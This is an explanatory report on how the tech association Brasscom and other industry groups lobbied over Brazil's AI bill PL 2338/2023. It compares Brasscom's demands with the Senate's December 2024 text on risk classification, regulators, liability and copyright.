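# Brasscom and industry lobbying over Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

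## Brasscom and the origins of the AI bill

PL 2338/2023 is a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that would set general rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in 2023, and the Senate passed a revised version in December 2024. It then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, for review. Brasscom, which represents technology companies, is one of many business associations that have tried to shape the text. Since at least 2022, it has pressed for a light, flexible law that existing regulators would enforce.

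The bill displaced an earlier and shorter one, PL 21/2020. In the justification attached to his own bill, Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, gives the early history, and the Senate's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), covers the rest:

- 2020 to 2021: Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduces PL 21/2020, and the Chamber passes it.
- February 2022: the Senate groups PL 21/2020 with two bills of its own, and Pacheco appoints a Commission of Jurists to draft a replacement for all three.
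- 6 December 2022: the commission delivers its report and a draft law.
- 3 May 2023: the draft enters the Senate as PL 2338/2023.
- August 2023: the Senate sends the bill to a temporary committee on AI, known as the CTIA.
- 5 December 2024: after several postponements, the CTIA approves a revised text.
- 10 December 2024: the full Senate passes that text and shelves PL 21/2020.

### What Brasscom is

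Brasscom's full name translates as the Association of Information and Communication Technology (ICT) and Digital Technology Companies. Under the statutes that Brasscom (2025) consolidated in September 2025, it is a non-profit civil association based in São Paulo. Its purpose is to promote the ICT sector, which the statutes define broadly to include software, hardware, telecommunications, cloud services, social networks, online marketplaces and AI. The statutes expressly allow it to lobby, including by working with every level of government on technology policy, proposing new laws, and representing members before public authorities. Another article prohibits "political" activity, which presumably means party politics, since a broader ban would conflict with the lobbying the statutes allow.

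In a November 2025 presentation, Brasscom (2025) counted 100 member business groups, including Apple and Oracle. It also had 43 institutional members, which are non-profit bodies such as teaching institutions. Brasscom's *Assembleia Geral Ordinária* (2026), the notice for a board election on 10 June 2026, gives a better idea of the large firms involved. The candidates came from Brazilian companies such as TOTVS, a software maker, and BRQ, an IT services firm, and from the local arms of IBM, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Accenture, Capgemini and NTT Data. The telecoms operators Vivo and Claro also put up candidates.

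Foreign technology companies are a large part of this membership, but not most of it. Gallindo (2022), in *Dia Nacional de Proteção de Dados no Brasil*, reported that a little over half of the 87 member groups at the time had Latin American capital and somewhat under a third had North American capital. Twenty had a business in AI.

A small group of members steers Brasscom. Eight founding members and eight "full" members, who pay and contribute more, share between 9 and 13 of the 11 to 15 board seats, while the 82 companies in the two lower business categories share two. Only the founders can change the statutes.

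Under the internal rules that Brasscom (2025) consolidated in March 2025, working groups of member companies draft the association's technical positions. If the companies disagree, the executive directors try to broker a consensus, and if that fails the board decides. A Brasscom position on AI is therefore negotiated, and may differ from what any single member would have asked for. Some members do want the association to work on AI. Cleber Morais, who runs AWS in Brazil, stood for the board in 2026 with three priorities, including a predictable regulatory environment that favours innovation, "especially in artificial intelligence".

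Brasscom's statutes allow it to raise money from membership dues, donations, sales of publications, investment income, and agreements with public and private bodies. Dues rise with a member's size and revenue. The internal rules contain no amounts, so they don't show how much any one company contributes or how much Brasscom spends on lobbying. The rules also provide for extra payments when Brasscom hires outside firms to represent members in court or before public agencies. The companies that sign up split the bill, and a company that wants its own matter taken up pays a further 20% of the contract as an administration fee.

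Two people have led Brasscom's staff during the life of the AI bill. Sergio Paulo Gallindo was executive president in 2022, and Affonso Nina held the post by October 2023. New Energy Events' *Affonso Nina*, an undated speaker biography, also gives him that title. According to the biography, he earlier sat on Brasscom's board and worked at HP and the IT group Sonda, and he belongs to the National Council for Industrial Development. The chair of the board is a separate role, held going into the 2026 election by Laércio Cosentino, the founder of TOTVS. He stood for another term, promising access to government ("trânsito institucional") as one of the things a chair needs.

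### Its standing before the AI bill

Brasscom was already lobbying on many other issues when it took up AI. In its report on 2021, Brasscom (2022) put tax, employment and competitiveness first among its three priorities. It described work in Congress on extending payroll tax relief, which lets employers in certain sectors pay social security contributions on their revenue instead of their wage bill. It also reported working on the constitutional amendment that made data protection a fundamental right. Both measures passed. After the pandemic, Brasscom gave up its São Paulo office but kept the one in Brasília.

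These are Brasscom's own accounts of its achievements, and an association has good reason to claim credit for votes that went its way. The court cases in the same report are somewhat firmer evidence, because Brasscom had a formal role in them. It joined Supreme Court litigation over the double taxation of software as an *amicus curiae*, an outside party that submits arguments to the court. It also proposed the binding ruling that exempts e-books and e-readers from tax. Neither case proves that Brasscom changed the result, but together they show that it knew how to work with Brazil's institutions well before the Senate took up AI.

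Brasscom also reaches legislators through its labour-market studies, which estimate how many technology workers Brazil needs and how many it trains. At a CTIA hearing on 25 October 2023, Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister who was chairing the session, brought up these studies unprompted to make a point about vocational training (Senado Federal, *10ª*, 2023, official transcript). Brasscom's *Demanda de Talentos*, a slide deck on the Senate's website, covers the same subject with 2024 data. It reports that telecoms companies added 3,166 workers up to April 2024, after losing 243 in the same months of 2023, and recommends teacher training and technology lessons from primary school onwards. None of this is about AI regulation, but a senator who already relies on Brasscom for jobs figures may be more willing to listen when it warns that a law will reduce employment.

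### PL 21/2020

The bill that the Chamber passed in 2021 mostly set out general guidelines for developing and using AI, along with principles such as non-discrimination, transparency and security. It left most detailed rules to the agencies that already supervised each industry. For example, the financial regulator would oversee banks' AI systems, and the energy regulator would oversee those of power companies.

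Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who helped Bismarck write the original version, told senators at the October 2023 hearing that the aim was never "to rush to regulate", according to the Senado Federal transcript. The drafters thought a single set of rules made little sense because AI systems and their risks differ. They wanted each sector's own body to issue rules, which Tauk called "regulated self-regulation". She cited the judiciary as an example. It had adopted its own resolution on the ethical use of AI in 2020 and had 64 AI systems in use by 2023.

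Tauk is a good witness to what the drafters intended, but not a neutral one. In the same testimony, she relayed complaints that the legislation dwelt on AI's dangers and neglected its benefits. Her example is also a favourable case for the sectoral approach, because the courts already had a body able and willing to write rules. There is no obvious equivalent of the telecoms agency for employers that screen job applicants with AI.

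Brasscom certainly worked on PL 21/2020. The foreword to the report on 2021 lists the AI bill's passage through the Chamber among the subjects on which Brasscom had given legislators a "technical and in-depth" view, but the wording is neutral. Better, though indirect, evidence of its position comes from June 2022, when the Senate was looking for a replacement. Brasscom (2022) then asked the jurists to let self-regulation cover most situations and to keep state commands for cases of strict necessity. That is close to the philosophy Tauk described, so it seems fair to infer that Brasscom was comfortable with the Chamber's approach, but neither document explicitly supports PL 21/2020.

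### The Commission of Jurists and its draft

At Senator Eduardo Gomes's suggestion, Pacheco, then the Senate's president, asked 18 legal specialists to write a new text instead of having the Senate amend PL 21/2020. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. Several members came from data protection, including Miriam Wimmer, later listed in the Senate's record as a director of Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD), and Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil. This may help explain why the draft was more like a data protection law than like PL 21/2020.

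The commission heard more than 70 experts, received 102 written submissions and commissioned a study of AI regulation in over 30 countries. Industry had a chance to speak on 29 April 2022, when Gallindo was on a panel about the experience of different sectors alongside the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and the banking federation Febraban, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

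Business groups took different positions that day. P&D Brasil, an association of Brazilian manufacturers that invest heavily in research, also wanted regulation by sector. But its legal adviser, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, told the jurists that the law had to settle the regulatory model, and he saw a role for a central body that would set basic rules and coordinate the sector regulators. The idea of a central body therefore had some support in industry, not only among lawyers.

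The draft became PL 2338/2023 when Pacheco introduced it. It departed from the Chamber's bill in three main ways.

The first was a set of rights for anyone affected by an AI system. People could learn in advance that they were dealing with one, ask for an explanation of a decision, contest decisions with significant effects, and request human review. They also had rights to privacy and to the correction of discriminatory bias. The company had 15 days, with one possible extension, to provide a free explanation in plain language. A person refused a loan by an automated system could demand the main reasons and challenge them, even if the banking regulator had no rule about it.

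Second, the bill sorted systems by risk and required suppliers to assess each one before putting it on the market. It banned a few uses, such as general social scoring by the state, and set heavier duties for a list of "high-risk" uses that included hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Companies had to carry out an impact assessment for high-risk systems, documenting possible harms, benefits and safeguards. Civil liability also depended on the level of risk. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless (strict liability). For other systems, the law would presume that the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise.

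The third departure was a supervising authority covering every sector of the economy. The bill let the federal executive choose the body. The authority could write rules, add to the list of high-risk uses after public consultation, suspend systems, and fine companies up to 2% of their Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per infraction. Sector regulators kept their roles and had to coordinate with it, but the authority would be the "central body" for applying the law. PL 21/2020 had put no such body above the sector regulators, and this was probably the change that mattered most to companies already used to dealing with their own regulator.

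In the bill's justification, Pacheco argued that there was no trade-off between protecting rights and creating new industries, because clear rules give companies the legal certainty to invest. Brasscom also emphasizes legal certainty, but it argued that rules written before the harms are known tend to be rigid and put investors off. Neither side could point to much experience, because hardly any country had a comprehensive AI law in force at the time. At the October 2023 hearing, Pontes praised the jurists' work but said that senators also needed to hear from people who develop and apply the technology. Nina was one of the eight speakers invited that day.

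### How a bill moves between the two houses

A Brazilian bill has to pass both the Senate and the Chamber. In each house, a rapporteur studies the bill and may propose a substitute text that replaces its entire wording. Once the first house has passed the bill, the second reviews it under article 65 of the constitution. If the second house approves it unchanged, the bill goes to the president, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. If the second house rejects it, the bill is archived. If the second house amends it, the bill returns to the first, which can accept or reject the changes but cannot make new ones.

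The choice of bill matters because the house where a bill begins has the last word on the other house's amendments. PL 21/2020 began in the Chamber, so deputies would have had the last word if the Senate had amended it. PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so any concession a company or association wins in the Chamber still has to get past the senators, who wrote the stricter text.

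## What Brasscom asked for and what the Senate text granted

In June 2022, Brasscom gave its fullest account of the law it wanted in a 21-page submission to the Commission of Jurists. The commission had not yet written its draft, so Brasscom was arguing about principles. It based its case for self-regulation on responsive regulation, a theory in which enforcement forms a pyramid, with self-regulation at the base and penalties such as fines at the top. Brasscom noted that the telecoms and electricity regulators, Anatel and Aneel, had begun to work this way. It thought the model suited a technology that changes faster than legislation.

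Affonso Nina, the last speaker at the CTIA hearing on 25 October 2023, warned senators that the bill could become a "handbrake" on Brazil, according to the Senado Federal transcript. He put AI investment in Brazil at about 70 billion reais between 2023 and 2026, and said the country had already missed several waves of technology. He complained that the bill exaggerated the risks of AI and would create a central agency. He didn't mention responsive regulation, liability or who should classify systems. Nothing he said contradicts the 2022 paper, which predates the bill, so Brasscom seems to have changed its emphasis but not its position.

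Most of the article numbers below follow the substitute text that Senator Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, put forward in *Complementação de Voto* shortly before the committee voted in December 2024. The Senado Federal record shows that the full Senate then passed the committee's text with one change of wording, in article 44. The verdicts on what the Senate accepted concern only how closely the text matches what Brasscom wanted. Other groups made some of the same demands, so a match does not prove that Brasscom influenced the text.

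### Which systems the law covers

Brasscom wanted the law to apply only to high-risk systems, but not to list them. It argued that the same software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so each company should judge its own case by the severity, scale and probability of harm. It said several uses should normally stay outside the law, including fraud detection, network security and predicting customer complaints. It also wanted lighter treatment for systems that don't deal with people, such as those that analyse weather data or look for factory defects.

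Brasscom also argued that even a system posing an "unacceptable" risk should be banned by law only after a concrete assessment had found that the expected benefits did not offset or mitigate the risks.

Pacheco's 2023 bill instead set rules for every level of risk and included a list of 14 high-risk uses that the authority could extend (articles 17 and 18).

The December 2024 text kept this structure but narrowed it. Article 13 still banned some uses, including autonomous weapons and social scoring by the state. Article 14 listed 12 high-risk uses. Credit scoring was no longer one of them, although a regulator might still treat some lending decisions as high-risk under the item on access to essential private services. AI in healthcare counted as high-risk only where it posed a significant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. The item on employment still covered hiring, promotion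 and dismissal, but no longer covered the allocation of tasks, which delivery and ride-hailing apps automate.

Gomes defended keeping the list open. He argued that a closed list would freeze the law and give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses were not on it. But he accepted that regulators should have less discretion. Article 16 required them to consult the public and study the regulatory impact before adding a use. Article 15 also let them consider a system's safeguards and expected benefits, which Brasscom had wanted them to weigh.

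Brasscom got more of what it wanted on individual rights. In 2022 it had asked the jurists to limit the review of automated decisions to exceptional, high-risk cases. The 2023 bill granted the rights to an explanation and to human review regardless of a system's level of risk, but article 6 of the December text reserved both for people affected by high-risk systems. Under article 5, everyone else kept the rights to know that they were dealing with AI, to privacy and to protection from discrimination. Brasscom had also wanted "review" to mean an explanation of how the system reaches decisions, without reopening the individual case, but the Senate didn't accept that.

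The definition of AI also moved towards Brasscom's position. Brasscom feared that a broad definition would cover almost all modern software, and recommended the OECD's definition instead. The 2023 bill expressly included systems based on logic and knowledge representation. The December text dropped that phrase and closely followed the OECD's updated wording, but it left out the explicit exclusion for ordinary automation that Brasscom had also requested.

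One exemption in article 1 covers services that only provide infrastructure for storing and transporting data. Brasscom didn't ask for this exemption in its 2022 paper, but it is useful to the cloud and telecoms companies among Brasscom's members.

The Senate text partly met Brasscom's demand on scope. Brasscom lost on the list and the bans, but the heaviest obligations now applied to fewer systems.

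### Assessing a hiring system

Brasscom proposed that companies carry out a simple pre-assessment, followed by a full impact assessment if the system might be high-risk. The law would set out the basic components, and companies would take the details from industry codes and international standards.

Consider a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Under Brasscom's scheme, it would go through four steps:

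1. **Pre-assessment.** The company checks the software against general criteria in the law. Brasscom itself gives hiring as an example of AI that deals with people, so the software would probably need a closer look.
2. **Impact assessment.** The company estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and how far humans are involved. It also counts the benefits, and the cost of leaving the job to human recruiters, who have biases of their own.
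3. **Safeguards.** It reduces the risk, for example by training the software on broader and better data.
4. **Residual risk.** It assesses the risk that remains. If this is low, the company may treat the software as outside the law.

The last step matters most because the company itself would decide that the AI law's duties no longer applied. A rejected applicant could still rely on other laws, including the right under Brazil's data protection law to request a review of fully automated decisions.

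The 2023 bill also had the company judge its own system first, by requiring the supplier to carry out a preliminary assessment (article 13). The authority could overrule the result, and the supplier risked a penalty if the assessment was false or incomplete. Hiring software would then need a full impact assessment by a functionally independent team (articles 22 and 23). This assessment had to record benefits and residual risk, much as Brasscom wanted, but a low residual risk did not exempt the company from the law. The company also had to involve the public in updating the assessment and publish its conclusions.

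Nina warned senators of a regulator that would force educational AI, for example, through a screening before it reached the market. The bill did require screening, but the supplier would have done it, and the articles on assessment did not make companies wait for the authority's approval.

The December text made the preliminary assessment optional. Article 12 treats it as good practice, and a company that does one may get credit if it later faces a penalty. Gomes wrote that he had considerably relaxed the rules on assessment in the name of economic freedom. Making it optional went further than Brasscom's 2022 proposal, in which companies would carry out at least a simple pre-assessment.

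The hiring software would still be high-risk because article 14 lists the screening and evaluation of candidates. Article 25 would therefore require an impact assessment. Applicants could ask for an explanation and a human review. Under article 8, people would have to supervise the system unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

The company could avoid the high-risk classification in two ways. Article 14 exempts AI that has no influence on the outcome or performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts CVs to a common format would probably qualify, but software that ranks them would not. Under article 16, the company could also send the regulator its preliminary assessment and argue that the system was not high-risk. It could point to its safeguards, as in Brasscom's scheme, but the regulator would make the final decision.

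The Senate text gave Brasscom most of the flexible procedure it wanted, but did not let companies exempt a system from the law based on their own assessment.

### Can companies classify themselves?

Brasscom's main argument for self-classification is that the organisations that build and use a system are best placed to assess and document its risks. This is a reasonable argument for letting them make the first assessment, since a regulator would have to get much of the information from them anyway, and few agencies could examine every AI product in advance.

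It is a weaker argument for letting companies decide, because a company saves money by finding its own product low-risk. Brasscom treats this as an advantage, because companies will invest more in safeguards if doing so reduces their regulatory burden. But the same incentive rewards a company for being optimistic about how well its safeguards work, since under Brasscom's scheme the law would no longer cover it.

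Brasscom proposed independent certification to address the problem of trust. An outside body would check a company's practices against the law and international standards, and companies would want the certificate to impress customers and authorities. This would help, but Brasscom wanted companies to be free to use any internationally recognised certifier, and because certification would be voluntary, the companies most in need of an outside check might be the least likely to seek one. The December text adopted part of this idea by allowing regulators to accredit bodies that help companies classify their systems (article 16).

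Civil society groups worried about the people affected by AI. *Nota Técnica Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), by the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, defends regulation as a way to stop AI from perpetuating structural discrimination and calls for transparency and diversity from the design stage onwards. In hiring, for example, an applicant rejected because of a biased ranking sees only the rejection, and the employer may not notice the pattern either, so if nobody complains, the company can sincerely conclude that the risk is low.

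Commenting on a draft in May 2024, the consumer institute Idec (2024) objected to the exceptions in article 14, which it called a critical point, and asked senators to classify credit scoring as high-risk. The December text still had exceptions and left credit scoring off the high-risk list. The exception for AI that doesn't influence a decision could be hard to police, since an employer can claim that its recruiters don't rely on the AI's ranking of candidates.

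Even so, several critics preferred the compromise to no law. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supports the 28 November version, despite what the group saw as setbacks for workers' rights. In Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede said the approved text guaranteed the minimum for the safe use of AI.

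### The regulator

Brasscom's clearest demand was that Brazil not have a central AI regulator. Nina gave the example of a new medicine developed with AI. The health regulator, Anvisa, already approves medicines, so he saw no need to regulate the technology separately. He also predicted that a special agency for AI would soon lead to calls for one for quantum computing.

Brasscom proposed an advisory council instead of a regulator, with equal representation for government, business and civil society. The council would commission studies, recommend standards, propose research programmes and represent Brazil in technical forums. It would have no power to issue binding rules or punish anyone.

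The December text replaced the 2023 bill's central authority (articles 32 and 33) with a network, the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). A news report by Vilela names the ANPD, the data protection authority, as its coordinator. According to Palma's legal opinion, *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025), the coordinating authority runs the SIA, issues general rules on AI, and regulates activities that have no regulator of their own (articles 45 to 47).

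The change strengthened sector regulators considerably. Under the text, they are not subordinate to the coordinator, and article 16 gives their rules precedence on the technical aspects of AI in their markets. They also receive the impact assessments and specify which systems count as high-risk. For a bank or a telecoms operator, this is close to what Brasscom wanted.

It helps the company with the hiring software less. Recruitment has no sector regulator, so the ANPD would probably regulate it directly. Nina had listed data protection among the existing sector rules that companies should follow, but he presumably did not mean that the data protection regulator should coordinate all the other regulators.

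The Senate did not adopt the council either. Gomes rejected a proposal to give business confederations three seats in the SIA, arguing that the system existed to coordinate public bodies, not to represent different parts of society.

The design may still change. In 2025 the federal executive drafted a separate bill to establish the SIA. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), from the Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB), reproduces the draft bill. The bill's first article puts a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence at the top of the SIA and makes it responsible for formulating, coordinating and supervising national policy. The council would be much more powerful than the advisory council Brasscom had in mind.

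The Senate thus refused Brasscom's demand for no central regulator, but largely met its demand that existing agencies should lead in their own sectors.

### Liability

On liability, Brasscom asked legislators to rely on existing civil law and to make fault the basis for compensation. An AI product may involve a data supplier, a developer, a vendor and a business that uses it, and each controls only part of the result. Brasscom argued that strict liability could make a company pay for another company's mistake, or for behaviour nobody could have predicted. It accepted that courts might reverse the burden of proof in specific cases, requiring the company to show it was not at fault.

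The unpredictability of AI can also support strict liability, because when a system causes harm that its developer could not foresee, a fault rule would often leave the victim to bear the loss. Idec opposed Brasscom's position and wanted strict and joint liability for all AI systems, partly because the businesses that use AI often know much less about it than their suppliers do.

The 2023 bill fell between the two, with strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. Even under strict liability, each company would pay only in proportion to its part in the harm (article 27).

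The December text dropped this scheme and left liability to existing law. Article 35 leaves consumer cases under the Consumer Protection Code, which generally imposes strict liability on suppliers. Article 36 leaves other cases under the Civil Code and special legislation, and requires courts to consider the system's autonomy and level of risk when they decide which kind of liability applies. Under article 37, a judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the way the system works makes the case excessively hard to prove.

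A rejected job applicant is probably not a consumer, so the outcome would be less certain than under the 2023 bill. The applicant might have to prove fault, though article 37 could make this easier. But the Civil Code imposes strict liability for activities that are inherently risky to others, and a court could decide that automated hiring is one of them.

The Senate partly met Brasscom's demand. It removed the automatic strict liability that Brasscom opposed and relied on existing law, as Brasscom had asked, but did not make fault-based liability the general rule.

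### Was the result responsive regulation?

The Senate may have moved in the wrong direction by Brasscom's 2022 standard. In *Atuação parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA*, an article in a University of Brasília journal, Dalmoro (2025) compared four versions of the bill: the 2023 original, Gomes's first report of June 2024, the committee's final report and the text the Senate passed. Dalmoro, a doctoral student who also works for the Senate, used software to count selected terms and map the connections between them.

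The bill grew from 45 articles to 80, and Dalmoro concluded that it became more prescriptive and less responsive. Detailed rules leave a regulator less room to respond to a company's conduct and may encourage companies to do no more than complete a checklist. Dalmoro still found some elements of a responsive approach, including stronger regulators and support for self-regulation, and recommended that the Chamber combine parts of both versions.

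This doesn't necessarily contradict the concessions described above, because a law can grow longer without placing heavier burdens on companies. Some of the new provisions constrain regulators or create exceptions for companies, and counting terms can't easily distinguish these from new duties. Dalmoro also considers the final sanctions more detailed and robust than the original ones, but the 2023 bill already had six kinds of penalty, ranging from a warning to a ban on processing particular databases. The study provides stronger evidence that the law became more elaborate than that it became stricter for business.

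### Demands and outcomes

| Brasscom's demand | 2023 bill | December 2024 text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover only high-risk systems | Covers all risk levels | Covers all risk levels, but reserves some rights for high-risk cases (arts. 5–6) | Partly met |
| No list of high-risk uses | 14 uses (art. 17) | 12 uses, open to additions (arts. 14–16) | Refused |
| Companies classify their own systems | Company assesses; authority can overrule (art. 13) | Company may assess; regulators have the final say (arts. 12, 16) | Partly met |
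| Simple, flexible assessments | Preliminary assessment for all; detailed impact assessment for high-risk systems (arts. 13, 22–26) | Preliminary assessment optional; lighter impact assessment for high-risk systems (arts. 12, 25) | Mostly met |
| No central regulator | Central authority (arts. 32–33) | ANPD coordinates and fills gaps (arts. 45–47) | Refused |
| Existing regulators lead in their sectors | Must coordinate with the authority (art. 34) | Take precedence on technical matters (art. 16) | Mostly met |
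| Advisory council with equal seats | None | None; Gomes rejected business seats in the SIA | Refused |
| Fault-based liability | Strict for high-risk systems; presumed fault for others (art. 27) | Existing law, with reversal of the burden of proof in some cases (arts. 35–37) | Partly met |

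## How industry pressed the Senate in 2024

In 2024, business groups tried to change the bill through hearings, joint letters, amendments and direct talks with senators. Most of the public evidence concerns organisations other than Brasscom, especially the industry confederation CNI and ABES, the Brazilian Association of Software Companies. There is much less evidence about Brasscom, which two senators mentioned in committee and which signed a joint statement on copyright in December.

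### Hearings, talks and amendments

The CTIA held hearings on 1, 2 and 3 July, and another on 4 September about self-regulation. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists Marcelo Almeida, ABES's director of government relations, among the guests for the first hearing, which was about how to classify risk. Brasscom's best-documented testimony is still the speech Nina gave in October 2023, six months before Gomes presented his preliminary text.

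Some of the private talks came up at a committee meeting on 9 July. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the official transcript, Gomes complained about institutions that negotiate ten points, get nine of them, and then publish a note attacking the committee's whole work over the tenth. Senator Carlos Viana, the chair, gave the same figures for a confederation he wouldn't name. He presumably meant CNI, because he was answering Senator Izalci Lucas, who had just cited a CNI report. That share is high, but Gomes and Viana both had an interest in showing that industry had little left to complain about.

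Izalci later added that several other bodies shared CNI's concerns about the July text, and he named Brasscom first. He didn't say which concerns Brasscom shared or whether it had lobbied him.

According to the Senado Federal transcript for 28 November, Gomes thanked about 30 organisations for contributing to the text, including Brasscom, the telecoms regulator Anatel, and critics of industry such as Idec. A week later he thanked a shorter list of organisations for supporting it. That list included CNI, the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, but not Brasscom.

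Amendments are harder to trace because the transcripts list them under senators' names, even if an association suggested the wording. Some senators proposed matching amendments. Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, for example, all proposed dropping the internal governance requirement that companies designate an officer, and Gomes agreed. The three also sought similar changes to the law's scope. An association may have sent all of them a draft, but senators also copy from one another.

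### Two joint letters

Gomes presented his preliminary text on 24 April and gave the public until 8 May to comment (Senado Federal minutes, 2024). Twenty-four business entities replied on 3 May in Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024). They included the electronics industry association ABINEE, the Latin American Internet Association, ABES and FecomercioSP, which represents commerce in São Paulo state.

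The signatories already liked a good deal of the draft. They praised its larger role for sector regulators, its more flexible criteria for high-risk systems, and its support for certification and self-regulation. They also welcomed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. But they wanted changes in five areas:

- **Regulator.** The SIA should be a collegiate body in which no agency outranks the others, and the articles giving powers to a central authority should go.
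- **Liability.** Existing law already provides for strict liability where it is needed, so the bill should not create a new regime.
- **Individual rights.** Almost every company will soon have some AI in its systems, and new rights could bring lawsuits on an unprecedented scale.
- **Penalties.** New sanctions could punish a company twice for the same conduct.
- **Governance.** The assessments were too detailed and costly, and often duplicated duties under other laws.

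Industry groups also asked for more time. The bill had grown from about 40 articles to 70, and the committee hoped to vote in May so that the law would be ready for the G20 summit in November.

The digital economy association camara-e.net hosts another letter, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*, which is undated and has 36 signatories. Eleven of them also signed the May letter. The signatories argue that existing law already deals with many of the harms AI could cause, and an annex gives examples such as the consumer code and the health regulator's rules for medical software. They oppose a central regulator with powers to make rules and punish companies, and they ask Congress to study the regulatory impact before voting on any general, prescriptive AI law. Both letters cite Brazil's 35th place in one AI ranking and 16th in another in nearly the same words,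 so the drafters probably shared material.

Brasscom signed neither letter and was not part of the pressure these coalitions applied. It may have agreed with most of what both letters said, since its views on liability and a central regulator were similar, and it may have preferred to speak for itself.

The consultation would be a better source for Brasscom's views. It drew more than 2,000 pages of comments in two weeks, but on 17 May the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio) complained that the Senate had published none of them. ITS Rio's *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024) calls for the release of every contribution.

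### The July postponement

Gomes presented a full report on 18 June and revised it on 4 July, after the three hearings. The revision made the rules less rigid, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024), but the committee still put off its vote. On 9 July, Viana postponed the vote again, this time without setting a date.

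He said the committee would not vote until senators had clarified the text "point by point", because a very contentious bill would fail in the full Senate or the Chamber. He blamed part of the controversy on "populist" critics who spread misinformation on social media for attention and money. He also expected senators to be busy with the municipal elections in October. But Pacheco had said that morning that he wanted a vote before the recess began on 18 July.

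Industry's objections clearly played some part in the delay. Izalci used the CNI report to argue for postponement, and Congresso em Foco later attributed the postponements to deadlock with the productive sector and big tech. But the opposition also had its own complaint. Rogério said at the meeting that much of the text dealt with social networks and disinformation rather than AI. Gomes was also worried about the Chamber, where other Senate bills were sitting "in a drawer" because the two houses had no agreement. He added that the opposition and the government had each had the votes to pass the text at different times but had not forced it through.

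### ABES's objections on the eve of the vote

Gomes read out a new report on 28 November, and Viana scheduled the vote for 3 December. The day before the vote, ABES (2024) acknowledged some improvements but asked the committee to wait.

ABES first objected to the copyright chapter, which it said would impose the world's most restrictive rules on training AI models. It also said that articles 29 and 30 treated all generative AI, which produces text or images, as inherently risky, and it wanted the duties in those articles to apply only to high-risk applications. It also opposed including content recommendation, such as a social network's feed, on the high-risk list. ABES considered this a threat to free expression because a body chosen by the executive would then regulate what people see online.

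ABES complained that senators had only three working days to study a heavily revised text. The complaint is fair for the November version but less convincing for the bill as a whole. By Gomes's count, the committee had already existed for 470 days, with five extensions and 149 amendments, and he said the affected industries had been slow to engage. ABES also rejected the argument that the Chamber would fix any problems later, because nobody could guarantee that it would.

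It also claimed that the bill was stricter than the EU's AI Act, but apart from a remark on copyright, the paper doesn't compare their specific provisions. Instead, it reports that 60% of European companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment. That figure concerns regulation in general, and the AI Act's obligations had not yet taken effect.

### The dispute of 3 December

The committee did not vote on 3 December either. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) shows that another revised report went onto the agenda at 12:40 and the meeting had been called off by 16:02. Congresso em Foco reported that opposition and government senators had questioned two points and Gomes had given both sides 48 hours to respond. Viana said the committee would then vote with or without a consensus. Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil*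 (2024), the joint statement on copyright, is timestamped 17:00 that day.

Congresso em Foco did not name the two points, but they were very probably information integrity and copyright. Rogério closed his speech at the 5 December meeting with these "two points", according to the Senado Federal transcript. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, singled out the same two for praise.

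"Information integrity" meant the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information. Rogério objected that somebody would have to decide what was reliable, and feared a "ministry of truth". Earlier in the meeting, Senator Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party (PT) had defended the idea, saying that the bill dealt with those who produce AI, not with those who spread its output. He argued that someone who asks an AI system for an article should be able to trust what it says.

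Rogério got most of what he wanted. Gomes took internet applications, including recommendation systems, off the high-risk list in response to amendments from Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci. Gomes called the item too generic and said its imprecision could harm free expression. He rejected two amendments that would have kept or reworded it.

Gomes also removed threats to information integrity, free expression and democracy from the grounds on which regulators could add new high-risk uses. He deleted article 31, which linked generative AI to information integrity. At Rogério's request, he added article 77 to prevent readings of the law that would restrict free expression. The only report listed between 28 November and the vote is dated 3 December, so he may have made these changes before the 48-hour delay rather than during it.

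ABES had asked for much of this. The recommendation item was removed, as ABES wanted, and Gomes deleted article 31, which ABES had wanted reworded. But he kept article 15, which ABES wanted to remove, and the reference to information integrity in article 42, on reporting serious incidents.

Industry did worse on copyright. Rogério supported paying creators but, like ABES, thought the rules belonged in copyright law. He didn't press the point in committee, and the copyright chapter stayed in the bill with some adjustments. Creators had also been lobbying, and Randolfe cited a letter of support from artists including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres.

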